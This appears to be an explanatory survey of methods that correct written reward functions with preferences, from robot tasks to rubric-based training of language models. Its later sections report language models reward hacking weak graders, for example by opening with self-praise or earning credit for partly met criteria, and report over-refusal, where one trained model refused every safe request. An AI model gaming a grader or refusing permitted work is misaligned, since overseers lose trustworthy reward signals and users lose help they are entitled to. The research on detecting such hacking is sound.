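*Residual Reward Models* derives the penalty on g from a probability model. Before seeing any preferences, the algorithm assumes that the true reward follows a normal distribution centred on the written reward, with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the most probable reward given the preferences is the one that minimises

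preference loss + g² / (2σ²)

One line of the paper's derivation has a plus where this term needs a minus, but the final formula is correct. A penalty of 0.1·g² corresponds to a variance of 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.2, so choosing 0.1 means assuming that the written reward for a red-eye is typically off by about 2.2.

In practice, the researchers replace the penalty with a hard limit by ending the network in a tanh function, which keeps every correction between −1 and 1. Enough preferences can outweigh a quadratic penalty, but no number of them can push g past a hard limit. With a limit of 1, the red-eye's score could never fall below −7 and the $8 flight's could never rise above −7, so the program could not learn the buyer's preference.

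This is why the scale of the written reward matters. The four written rewards have a standard deviation of 1.87, and dividing by it shrinks the gap between the two flights from 2 to 1.07. The correction can then reverse the ranking by lowering one flight and raising the other. In robot tasks the limit applies to each step, so corrections can total up to 50 over a 50-step clip.

The paper describes this normalisation in two ways. In the main text, the researchers subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. In the appendix, they only divide, and only if the standard deviation is above 1, which they say made no difference in the reported experiments. Anyone applying the method to a reward in dollars or points would need to decide which version to use.

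The uncorrected part, which the researchers call the prior reward, came from three sources. Hand-written rewards penalised the distance from a robot's hand to an object and from the object to its goal or, for walking robots, a torso that wasn't upright. GPT-5 wrote others as code. The rest were learned from demonstrations, usually 50 per task, by inverse reinforcement learning and then frozen. In all three cases, the correction network receives the prior reward's value as an input, along with the state and action.

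### Results with robots

The main experiment covered eight simulated tasks: four with a robot arm, two of those four again using camera images, and two with walking robots. The researchers trained with ten random seeds, and a program answered the preference questions according to the true reward. They mainly compared their method with PEBBLE, a standard method that learns the whole reward from preferences. With any of the three priors, the corrected rewards generally led to faster learning than PEBBLE.

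GPT-5's rewards did better than the hand-written ones for the arm but led to slower learning for walking. This is because its code for the two-legged walker adds up scores for speed, posture and height, so a robot that stands still collects half of the maximum reward. The true reward multiplies posture by speed, and standing still earns only a sixth of the maximum. The correction therefore had to cancel part of the prior before it could add anything useful. The hand-written reward for an upright torso left more out, but it gave the robot less reason to stand still.

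In an ablation on two arm tasks, agents trained on the prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time. With the correction they reached 100%, even when the prior covered only the distance from the hand to the object. Keeping the prior fixed also helped. When the researchers used preferences to retrain a reward learned from demonstrations, success at pressing a button stalled at 20%, and the network almost stopped changing as soon as the training objective switched. Adding a correction to the same learned reward gave 100% success.

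The prior also protected against bad answers, up to a point. These are the success rates at pressing a button:

| Reward | Answers drawn from the Bradley–Terry model | 10% of answers flipped | 15% of answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences alone | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written, with correction | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Written by GPT-5, with correction | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
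| Learned from demonstrations, with correction | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The tests with flipped answers used a different preference method, called MRN, and longer training, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Still, with 15% of answers flipped, every corrected reward did worse than the 60% that the best uncorrected reward reached in the ablation. At that error rate, correcting a reward may make it worse.

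Five volunteers also taught a simulated arm to open a window, with a budget of 400 comparisons. The corrected reward again led to faster learning and more success than PEBBLE. The screen showed each clip's total reward as a hint for close calls, but nobody could provide this hint in a real application. The volunteers didn't always follow it. In one type of comparison, most of them chose the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy.

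Finally, the researchers transferred policies from simulation to a real arm and tested each over 100 trials.

| Task | Simulated training steps | PEBBLE | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 150,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Push | 600,000 | 50% | 70% |
| Push | 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Pick up and reach | 600,000 | 0% | 85% |
| Pick up and reach | 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

On the pushing task, the advantage was mostly speed. On the hardest task, the robot may never have learned to pick up the block without a prior that drew its hand towards it. A program supplied all the preferences during simulation, so these trials test how well the policies transfer to the real robot, but not whether a person could teach it.

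### A prior reward with the wrong sign

One experiment in the paper used a reversed prior, which rewarded the arm for keeping away from the button. An agent trained on this prior alone learned nothing useful, but one trained with the correction as well reached 100% success.

A reversed reward is easy to correct because it contains the same information about distance as the original. The network receives the reversed reward's value as an input, so it only has to learn that lower values go with preferred behaviour. The prior was also small enough, at most about 1 per step, for a bounded correction to outweigh it. Within 50,000 steps, the corrected reward predicted nearly all preferences.

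The experiment shows that plentiful, accurate preferences can override a consistently wrong prior, but not that the method tolerates the errors people usually make. If the flight buyer had written +1 per dollar by mistake, the correction could learn to reverse it from her choices between cheap and expensive flights. But if she had left out a penalty for red-eyes, only a comparison that involves a red-eye could reveal the omission, because the written reward doesn't depend on whether a flight is a red-eye. With a reversed prior, the agent also learned a door-unlocking task more slowly than with PEBBLE.

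### Preference-based reward repair

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the same sum for written rewards that lead agents badly astray. The method, preference-based reward repair, relies on a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few examples of human driving. Each round has four steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Sample k trajectories from the agent and k from the reference policy.
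3. Ask for a preference between each of the agent's trajectories and each of the reference policy's, which makes k² questions.
4. Refit g to all the preferences collected so far.

The reference policy doesn't have to be good, as long as comparing it with the agent exposes what is wrong with the agent's behaviour. For example, a person comparing two self-driving cars that never merge learns little about merging, but the fault is obvious when one of them is compared with a car that does merge.

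The second difference from residual reward models is the loss, which has three terms:

L(g) = L_pref + λ₁ · mean of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ · mean of g(τ⁺)²

L_pref is the usual preference loss, the sum of −log P(answer) over all the answers. The paper's formula for L_pref omits the minus sign, so minimising it as printed would favour a reward that predicts the answers badly. The λ₁ mean covers the pairs the written reward ranked correctly, and the λ₂ mean covers the pairs it misranked. τ⁺ is the trajectory the person preferred, and g(τ) is the discounted sum of corrections along a trajectory.

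Each term prevents a different problem:

- L_pref prevents the corrected reward from contradicting the preferences.
- The λ₁ term prevents g from changing the reward where it already gave the right ranking. If the buyer prefers the $7 nonstop to the $6 flight with a stop, as her written reward predicts, both scores should stay as they are.
- The λ₂ term prevents g from fixing a wrong ranking by raising the preferred trajectory, so it has to lower the other one. In the earlier table, this would lead the program to the $7 flight instead of the $8 one.

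The λ₂ term suits rewards that score some bad behaviour too highly. Training tends to expose these errors because an agent seeks out whatever behaviour the reward overrates. In case this assumption about the reward is wrong, both λs shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so the preferences eventually dominate.

The method can still stop improving before it reaches the best behaviour. Suppose there is also a $9 nonstop daytime flight to an airport near the buyer's home, and she would pay $4 extra for that. Its true reward is −5, the highest of any flight, but her written reward gives it −9. If the reference policy always buys the $8 flight, one preference is enough to lower the red-eye's reward, and the program switches to the $7 flight. She prefers that to the $8 flight, as the written reward predicts, so the λ₁ term discourages any further change. Neither policy ever buys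 the $9 flight, so she never compares it with another. The paper gives an abstract example of the same problem, in which the agent ends up better than the reference policy but short of the best behaviour.

### What the theory covers

The paper also describes a version of the algorithm that explores more. This version tracks which policies could still be the best, given the answers so far, and how uncertain the difference between each pair of them is. It compares the agent with the reference policy only if both could still be the best and their difference is nearly as uncertain as that of the most uncertain pair. Otherwise it compares the most uncertain pair. A constant C₁, which must be at least 1, sets how close the two uncertainties must be.

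For this version, the total regret after T rounds grows no faster than about C₁√T, ignoring other constants and logarithms. Running 100 times as many rounds raises this bound only about tenfold, so the bound on average regret per round falls. The proof assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The bound doesn't apply to the version in the main experiments, which sets C₁ to 0 and always compares the agent with the reference policy. With neural networks, it isn't practical to calculate which policies might still be the best. Even in a check on three tiny environments with 729 policies each, the researchers had to shrink the theoretical uncertainty drastically for the algorithm to rule out any policies. With that change, regret grew more slowly than √T.

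A separate theorem for C₁ = 0 guarantees that once the agent's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The theorem assumes error-free preferences based on regret, comparisons of every possible pair of trajectories from the two policies, and a corrected reward that agrees with every answer. The main experiments don't meet these conditions either, because they used noisy preferences based on summed reward, so the evidence for the tested version is mostly experimental.

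### Results on four simulations

The researchers tested reward repair on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato simulations, using three random seeds and simulated preferences. They compared it with learning a reward from scratch, residual reward models, and methods that keep the agent close to the reference policy.

After two updates, reward repair did much better than every other method in all the simulations except traffic, where it matched learning from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every other method in every simulation, and its agents outperformed the reference policies. With six more seeds added, except in traffic, reward repair was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round, and no alternative was significantly better than reward repair once preferences had been collected.

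The method worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy, so a poor reference policy does little harm. It also worked with written rewards that were too harsh instead of too generous, though the tomato task then required more preferences. But when the researchers replaced the written reward in that task with a random neural network, the method did not perform well, so the written reward has to contain some information about the task.

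Both components of the method contributed. With the standard preference loss alone, reward repair was less stable and did worse in all four simulations. In the tomato task, the reference policy waters only a few tomatoes, but its trajectories usually win the early comparisons. Without the extra terms, g raised the reward along that policy's route, and the agent copied the route instead of looking for other tomatoes. Removing just one of the two extra terms hurt performance only in the pandemic and glucose simulations.

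The number of preferences the method uses is a serious practical concern. Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the glucose task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. The pairs reuse the same trajectories, but at one minute per comparison, one round of the pandemic task would still take a person more than 100 hours. The method used fewer preferences than its competitors, but nobody has shown that it works with a number a person could provide.

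The repaired rewards were also not always reliable when the researchers trained new agents on them for longer than the agents had trained during the repair. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but it eventually declined in the glucose simulation. This is probably because the preferences had corrected only the faults that agents could find in the usual training time, and longer training uncovered others. The researchers suggest training new agents for the same length of time as the agents in the repair. Anyone who wants a stronger agent will probably need to collect more preferences.

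### Why residual reward models did worse there

In the robot tasks, the prior reward usually drew the agent towards its goal, so comparisons between the agent's own attempts showed what progress looked like. In the tomato task, the written reward drew the agent to the sprinkler, which made every tomato look watered. The residual method compared this agent's trajectories with each other. The better ones watered a few more tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler, so the correction raised the reward along that route. The next agent took the same route, and the method never learned about the tomatoes elsewhere.

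The residual method lacked a source of different behaviour. Even with the three-term loss, it matched reward repair only in traffic. The comparison may also have put the residual method at a disadvantage. The researchers limited its correction to between −1 and 1, as in the original method, but they don't mention rescaling the written reward. Without rescaling, that limit may be far too small for some of these tasks.

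Learning a reward from preferences alone failed in another way. After 1,800 preferences in the tomato task, the learned reward function rewarded the agent for standing on a tomato's square, so the agent stayed on one. The person had always preferred trajectories that visited more tomatoes, and the network could not learn from this that only the first visit to each tomato counted. The written reward already distinguished first visits from repeat visits, so g didn't have to learn the difference.

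### Correcting both parts at once

Residual reward models and reward repair don't change the written part of the reward, but *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) does. A language model writes several candidate reward functions as code, and the system keeps the one that agrees with the most preferences. It then adds a reward learned from video clips. The system limits each part to between −0.5 and 0.5 so that neither can dominate. A vision-language model provides all the preferences, so no person is involved.

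Selecting reward code by task success can favour code that rewards unwanted behaviour. In a hammering task, the most successful code put a high weight on moving the nail, and the robot learned to hit the nail with the hammer's handle. Code that agrees with preferences between clips of behaviour is less likely to reward this.

The following success rates are for three of the seven tasks with rigid objects, along with the average over all seven:

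| Task | Code alone | Learned reward alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 59% | 9% | 100% |
| Hammering | 54% | 49% | 98% |
| Inserting a peg | 88% | 36% | 100% |
| Average of seven tasks | 83% | 59% | 99% |

For cloth, rope and water, the learned reward did better than the code, probably because the shape of a cloth is hard to describe with a few measurements. Combining the two again worked best. These results come from only three runs per task, but the differences are large.

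The vision-language model picked the clip with more progress 52% of the time and the other clip 15% of the time, and otherwise gave no preference. That was good enough for tasks like these, where everybody agrees on what success means.

### Keeping the written reward as a separate objective

A designer can also treat the written reward and the person's preferences as two objectives and give each a weight. According to *Residual Reward Models*, Marta and colleagues took this approach in 2023, and it required manual tuning of the weights to find an acceptable trade-off. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a recent example. At each step, its agent receives

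r = r_env + λ · r_human

where r_env is the environment's reward, r_human is a learned prediction of the person's reward, and λ sets how much the person's preferences count.

This looks like the written reward plus a correction, but it can behave very differently. A correction term makes the sum agree with the preferences. If r_human is a model of the preferences by itself, the sum may still contradict them. Suppose the program has learned the flight buyer's true reward perfectly and adds it to her written reward:

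| λ | $6 red-eye | $8 daytime flight | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 − 9 = −15 | −8 − 8 = −16 | Red-eye |
| 2 | −6 − 18 = −24 | −8 − 16 = −24 | Tie |
| 3 | −6 − 27 = −33 | −8 − 24 = −32 | Daytime flight |

With equal weights, the program still buys the red-eye, because the price enters the sum twice and the red-eye only once. Collecting more of her preferences would not change this, since the model of them is already perfect.

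Separate objectives make sense when the written reward is a requirement in its own right, not an approximation of what the person wants. For example, an employer might require a travel program to keep costs down whatever the traveller prefers. A correction learned from the traveller's choices could cancel that requirement. If the two objectives are weighted separately, the conflict stays visible and somebody can decide how to settle it.

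### Correcting actions instead of the reward

A person can also correct what the agent does and leave the reward function unchanged. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards*, show the person a short stretch of behaviour. The person may pick one moment in it and name a better action. The algorithm applies this correction to the agent's Q-values, which estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each state. For a state s and a corrected action a*, the penalty is

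max over a of [Q(s, a) + margin] − Q(s, a*)

where the margin is 0 for a* itself and a fixed positive number for every other action. The penalty disappears only when a* is ahead of every alternative by at least the margin. If the red-eye has a Q-value of −6, the daytime flight has −8 and the margin is 1, telling the program to buy the daytime flight creates a penalty of 3.

The agent first trains on the corrections alone, then on the proxy reward and the corrections together. The second stage spreads the effect of each correction to the states that lead up to it. To reduce the number of corrections needed, the algorithm also treats the agent's current choices in other states as if a person had approved them.

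In an Atari boxing game, the agent scored about 2 with the proxy reward alone, 25 with the better of two methods that used only corrections, and 62 with the proxy reward and corrections together. The simulated teacher scored 66. But the teacher in the Atari games had trained on the same proxy reward, so these scores are better evidence of faster learning than of repairing a faulty reward. The driving tests are more relevant to repair, because most of their proxy rewards differed from the one the teacher had trained on. Combining the proxy reward with corrections generally brought the agent close to the teacher's driving, whereas results with the proxy reward alone were unstable.

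In a small test with 500 corrections from people, a simulated car crashed in 41% of episodes when it only imitated the corrections, and in 22% when it also learned from a proxy reward that penalised crashes and nothing else. The car also drove slightly faster with the proxy reward, but a 22% crash rate is still very high.

Naming a better action conveys more than choosing between two clips, because it identifies the moment that went wrong. However, the person must know what the agent should have done, and Jiang and colleagues tested only tasks with a short list of possible actions. Corrected Q-values are also harder to reuse than a correction to the reward function, because they apply only to one agent in one environment. A reward correction can be used to train a new agent, and if it acts on a named feature such as red-eyes, people can read its value. Correcting the Q-values leaves the written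 reward without a penalty for red-eyes.

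## Written rules and rubrics in training language models

Developers of language models also combine written descriptions with judgements of behaviour. A prompt takes the place of the state, and the model's answer is the behaviour that is rewarded. Developers can fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, or they can write down what makes an answer good and have a second language model, the grader, check every answer against the text. Developers don't need a formula for politeness if the grader can recognise it, which removes an obstacle that remains in robotics.

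### From constitutions to rubrics

The broadest descriptions apply to every conversation. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compared answers using general principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful", and the developers trained a reward model on its choices. The principles therefore shaped the reward through the model's judgements of individual answers.

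Anthropic and OpenAI now publish detailed documents of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the text directly in training, including to produce synthetic data and to rank answers, as Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). OpenAI writes in its *Model Spec* (2025) that it is training its models to align to the document's principles.

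OpenAI gives few details of how it trains its models to follow its Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and says that different behaviours need different training techniques. It also says that its models don't fully follow the document. Training can lag behind a revision, it can't cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons. A published specification is therefore good evidence of what a company wants, but weak evidence of the reward its models were trained on.

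Narrower descriptions cover one kind of request, or even a single prompt. A list of weighted criteria for grading answers is called a rubric.

| Form | What it applies to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution or specification | Every conversation | Choose the less harmful answer. |
| Rules | One kind of request | A refusal should include a short apology and no judgemental language. |
| Rubric for one prompt | Every answer to that prompt | An answer about testing for carbon dioxide should mention that limewater turns milky. |
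| Comparison | Two answers | This answer is better than that one. |

A rubric for one prompt falls between a description of the whole task and a judgement of a particular answer. It covers only that prompt, but the grader can apply it to answers that nobody has seen. The most similar method in robotics is that of Ratner and colleagues, in which the designer writes a separate reward function for each environment. Their program infers one true reward from all the functions, whereas rubric training usually relies on the language model to generalise from thousands of separate rubrics.

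To test its models, OpenAI turned general rules in its specification into rubrics for specific prompts. It wrote 596 prompts for 225 clauses and gave each prompt a short rubric explaining what compliance means in that case.

### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward for an answer as

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the grader decides that the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. This is the same weighted sum that engineers write for robots, except that a language model measures the features. The researchers give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They phrase pitfalls positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", and weight them at 0.9.

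Suppose the flight buyer asks a chatbot whether to book a $6 red-eye or an $8 daytime flight, both nonstop. The rubric for her prompt has three criteria: the answer should recommend a flight and give its price (1.0), mention the number of stops (0.7), and explain the baggage rules (0.3). Answer A recommends the red-eye and meets all three. Answer B recommends the daytime flight because it avoids a night in the air, but it leaves out the baggage rules. A reward model trained on people's comparisons also scores both answers.

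| Answer | Rubric score | Preference-trained score | Sum | Sum with the rubric score multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (red-eye) | 2.0 / 2.0 = 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 10.5 |
| B (daytime) | 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85 | 1.3 | 2.15 | 9.8 |

The rubric alone favours A because it has no criterion about overnight flights. Adding the preference-trained score reverses this only if the rubric score's multiplier is below about 5.3.

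Many rubric systems sample a group of answers to the same prompt, subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. This cancels the effect of multiplying the total reward by ten, but not of multiplying only one of the terms that add up to it.

The criterion grades contain more information than a preference. As *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, one can work out a preference between two answers from their grades, but not the grades from the preference.

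### Adding rules to a preference-trained score

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a combination that OpenAI tested on unsafe requests. They started with a reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness, none of which involved such requests, and added a weighted sum of rule scores:

total reward = preference-trained score + Σ wᵢφᵢ

This resembles the correction term from robotics with the roles reversed. The part learned from preferences stays fixed, and the written part corrects it.

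The rules depend on whether the model should comply with a request, refuse it briefly, or, when somebody mentions self-harm, decline with empathy. The researchers broke each policy down into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology". A grader reads an answer, and the probability it assigns to "yes" for each statement becomes a feature φ. Further features combine these probabilities into classes such as "ideal" and "contains disallowed content". Each type of response has 18 to 23 features.

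To fit the weights, the researchers had a language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the disallowed content. The rules determine how the four should rank. For each pair, the algorithm then reduces the penalty

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

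which reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least 1.

Suppose the preference-trained model scores a preachy refusal 0.5 higher than the ideal one, so the penalty is 1.5. If the grader gives "judgemental" a probability of 0.9 for the preachy refusal and 0.1 for the ideal one, a weight of about −1.9 on that feature brings the penalty to zero. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type of response were enough. Fitting uses no human preferences. It ensures that the total is consistent with the rules, but it can't detect a wrong rule.

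The researchers compared three models. One trained only on helpfulness data, one also used human comparisons of answers to safety prompts, and one used the rules. These are the results when people on the research team checked the answers:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
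| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules removed more than half of the unsafe answers with little increase in unnecessary refusals. Human comparisons removed all of them but led the model to refuse about one safe request in seven. The paper favours the rules because its measure weights unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals equally, but a developer who worried mainly about unsafe answers could reasonably choose the human comparisons. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, Meta's Llama Guard classifier rated 99% of answers safe for the model trained on human comparisons, 95% for the one trained with the rules, and 86% for the one trained on helpfulness data only.

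The human comparisons also show that judgements can fail to reflect a written policy. The first model trained on them refused every safe request in the test. The annotators had followed detailed instructions, but only a third of the safe prompts in their data included a refusal marked as a bad answer. The researchers had to add more examples of bad refusals before they could fairly compare this method with rules. With rules, the grader penalises an unnecessary refusal whenever one occurs.

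The rules and the preference-trained score both helped. When the researchers used only the rules on safety prompts, unnecessary refusals rose slightly. When they added the rules to a reward model that favoured too many refusals, the share of safe requests that a medium-sized model complied with rose by about 16 percentage points. The method also depended on a capable grader. The largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly, and the smallest 44%, which is worse than guessing.

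### Rubrics and checklists compared with other rewards

Rules like these suit a policy that a company has already worked out. For open-ended questions, researchers now usually generate a rubric for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, based on reference answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In a separate experiment, they trained the model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. These are its scores on 1,000 other prompts from the benchmark:

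| Reward during training | Score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Generated rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric improved the score by about eight points without a reference answer and by about four with one. Generated rubrics did as well as human-written ones, as long as the model writing them was given a good answer.

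In the main experiments, the researchers also tried one generic list of criteria for all prompts, such as "response is concise". It did worse than separate rubrics for each prompt, which they attribute to the generic list missing what particular prompts require. The generic criteria all had equal weights, so some of the difference may come from the weighting. Still, the result suggests that broad descriptions leave out a lot of detail when questions vary as much as medical ones do.

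*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists more directly with preferences. The researchers generated checklists for 130,000 real user instructions. A large model graded answers on each checklist item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 grades per item. If a program could check the item exactly, they included its result in the average. They used the weighted scores to decide which of two answers was better, and trained a small Qwen model on these pairs. They trained other copies on pairs that two leading reward models had chosen.

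| Source of the preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | **55.1** | **44.8** |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Checklists | **84.1** | **75.3** | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first two benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two test general conversation. Only checklists improved results on all four, but Skywork did much better on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is overstated. The reward models were also better than checklists at predicting which of two answers people prefer. On safety questions, Skywork was right 93% of the time and checklists 71%. A checklist drawn from an instruction covers what the user asked for, which seldom includes safety.

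### Using rubrics and overall scores together

Rubrics and overall judgements have different strengths, so it makes sense to use both. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a rubric alone scored 77.0 on a benchmark for choosing the better answer, an overall rating scored 80.0, and the two together scored 84.7. The same language model produced both the rubric scores and the overall ratings, so the improvement didn't require a separate model trained on preferences.

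*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) tests the combination in training by adding the score from a separate preference-trained reward model to the rubric score. This improved a small model's results on difficult chat prompts. But if the preference-trained score is already higher for answers that state the price, a rubric criterion about the price counts it twice, much as the flight program did when it added the buyer's full reward to her written one. Removing the part of the preference-trained score that the criteria could predict improved the results further.

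The scores also need comparable scales. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) describes a released model whose reward is a weighted sum of accuracy, format, a repetition penalty, and a score learned from preferences. The developers standardise the preference score across the answers to each prompt before adding it to the others. Someone still has to choose the weights, but they then have the same meaning for every prompt.

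### Extracting criteria from preferences

Preferences can also help write the description. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts from a set of comparisons and looks for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to make the same choices. A language model suggests principles that might explain the comparisons. The software groups similar ones, keeps one from each group, tests these on the data, and discards those that do badly. People can read and edit the resulting list.

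*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) adds a repair step. The model receives comparisons that a principle gets wrong and others that it gets right, and must add exceptions to the principle that fix the errors without changing the correct judgements. Reward repair for robots similarly penalises changes to rankings that were already right.

Later methods fit the weights too, or produce a new rubric for each prompt. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) keeps a bank of criteria, selects the most relevant for each prompt, and fits their weights so that preferred answers outscore the others by a margin. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) alternates between training a rubric writer and a judge, rewarding both when the judge correctly predicts people's preferences.

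A rubric that predicts preferences may still have the wrong weights, because a preference doesn't show which property of the answer caused it. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem in emotional support conversations. It also rewards the rubric writer for ranking the weights by how often the preferred answer uses each kind of support.

In *C2* (2026), a judge predicted preferences less accurately when it used rubrics it had written itself. Training the judge on both helpful and misleading rubrics, using about 5,000 comparisons, corrected this. An eight-billion-parameter judge trained this way reached 78.5% accuracy, the same as with rubrics from a model four times its size.

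Whether written comments add much depends on what they are used for. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) analyses a dataset in which people gave preferences, scores and written comments on the same answers. The preferences alone contained most of the information needed to recover the group's overall preference, and the comments added little. This test favours preferences because it measures how well each kind of feedback recovers a preference. The survey's view is that comments are more useful for showing what went wrong and what to improve.

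### Adding criteria during training

A rubric written before training can't cover every habit that a model picks up later. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of self-praise, where a model may learn to begin with "The following advice is the most relevant" because this often leads the grader to rate the advice that way.

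One method adds criteria to a rubric during training by comparing answers from the model being trained with answers from an earlier version of it. At each step, another language model examines eight such pairs per prompt, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into new weighted criteria. The grader then uses the old and new criteria together to judge all answers to that prompt.

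The researchers also derive a limit on the harm that missing criteria can do. The error in each training update is at most

C × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where C depends on how strongly the model's parameters affect its answers. If a rubric lacks two criteria with weights of 3 and 2, adding the heavier one lowers the limit from 5C to 2C. This assumes that the new criterion is something people really care about and has the right weight. In the experiments, nobody checked this, since a language model wrote the new criteria.

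Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts with human-written rubrics. Adding criteria during training raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 46.4% to 55.0%. With an adjustment for answer length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably account for much of the improvement. With a separate set of 1,864 scientific and mathematical prompts, adding criteria raised accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 36.2% to 38.1%. Comparing two answers produced more useful criteria than examining one answer at a time.

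### Errors by the grader

Rubric scores can rise during training because the model has learned to exploit the grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this on medical and science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the grader had newly begun to mark as met were judged unmet by all three frontier models used as a check.

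With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. This also casts some doubt on Gunjal and colleagues' results, because they used GPT-4o-mini both to grade answers in training and to judge the final tests.

The graders' errors fell into three groups of similar size. They passed answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points that answers implied but never made, or accepted answers that were on the right topic but lacked the specific claim. Narrower criteria should reduce the first kind. The checklist researchers found that a model wrote narrower items when it first saw several answers of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. Training on these checklists also gave better results than using checklists written from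 the instruction alone.

Another remedy is to require the grader to quote supporting text for each criterion. *OPD Before RL* (2026) used such a grader to recheck answers that claimed to meet the rubric but lacked the requested explanation, which the model produced increasingly often. The paper also found that late in training, all eight answers received full marks for 41% of prompts. The rubric can't distinguish between those answers, so any further improvement has to come from another part of the reward.

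*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at every training step, so the rubric changes from step to step. It also grades answers to unfamiliar prompts with both the training grader and a stronger grader from another company, and tracks the gap between their scores to detect exploitation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested such detection methods in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They put known biases into a grader so that they could identify when a model began to exploit those biases.

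Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how probable those answers are under the same model without the rubric. This probability rises as the model learns what the rubric requires. In every run, it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the frontier models' rubric score. With the weak grader, the training reward was still rising at that point, so it gave no sign that training should stop.

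### Missing criteria and wrong weights

A better grader doesn't help when the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger grader. On medical questions, the judges chose the trained model for 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model for 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

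The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 9% for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing facts that an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. The trained model gave longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false, as one would expect from a partial reward function that leaves out brevity and accuracy. The evidence is limited because the judges were language models and the researchers ran each configuration only once.

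The simplest remedy is a criterion that applies to every prompt. The checklist researchers noticed that their model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so they added a requirement, at the maximum weight, that every response address the request directly, stay on topic, and suit its context. In effect, they put a short description of the whole task back into each checklist. Rezaei and colleagues found that criteria added during training worked better than these universal requirements.

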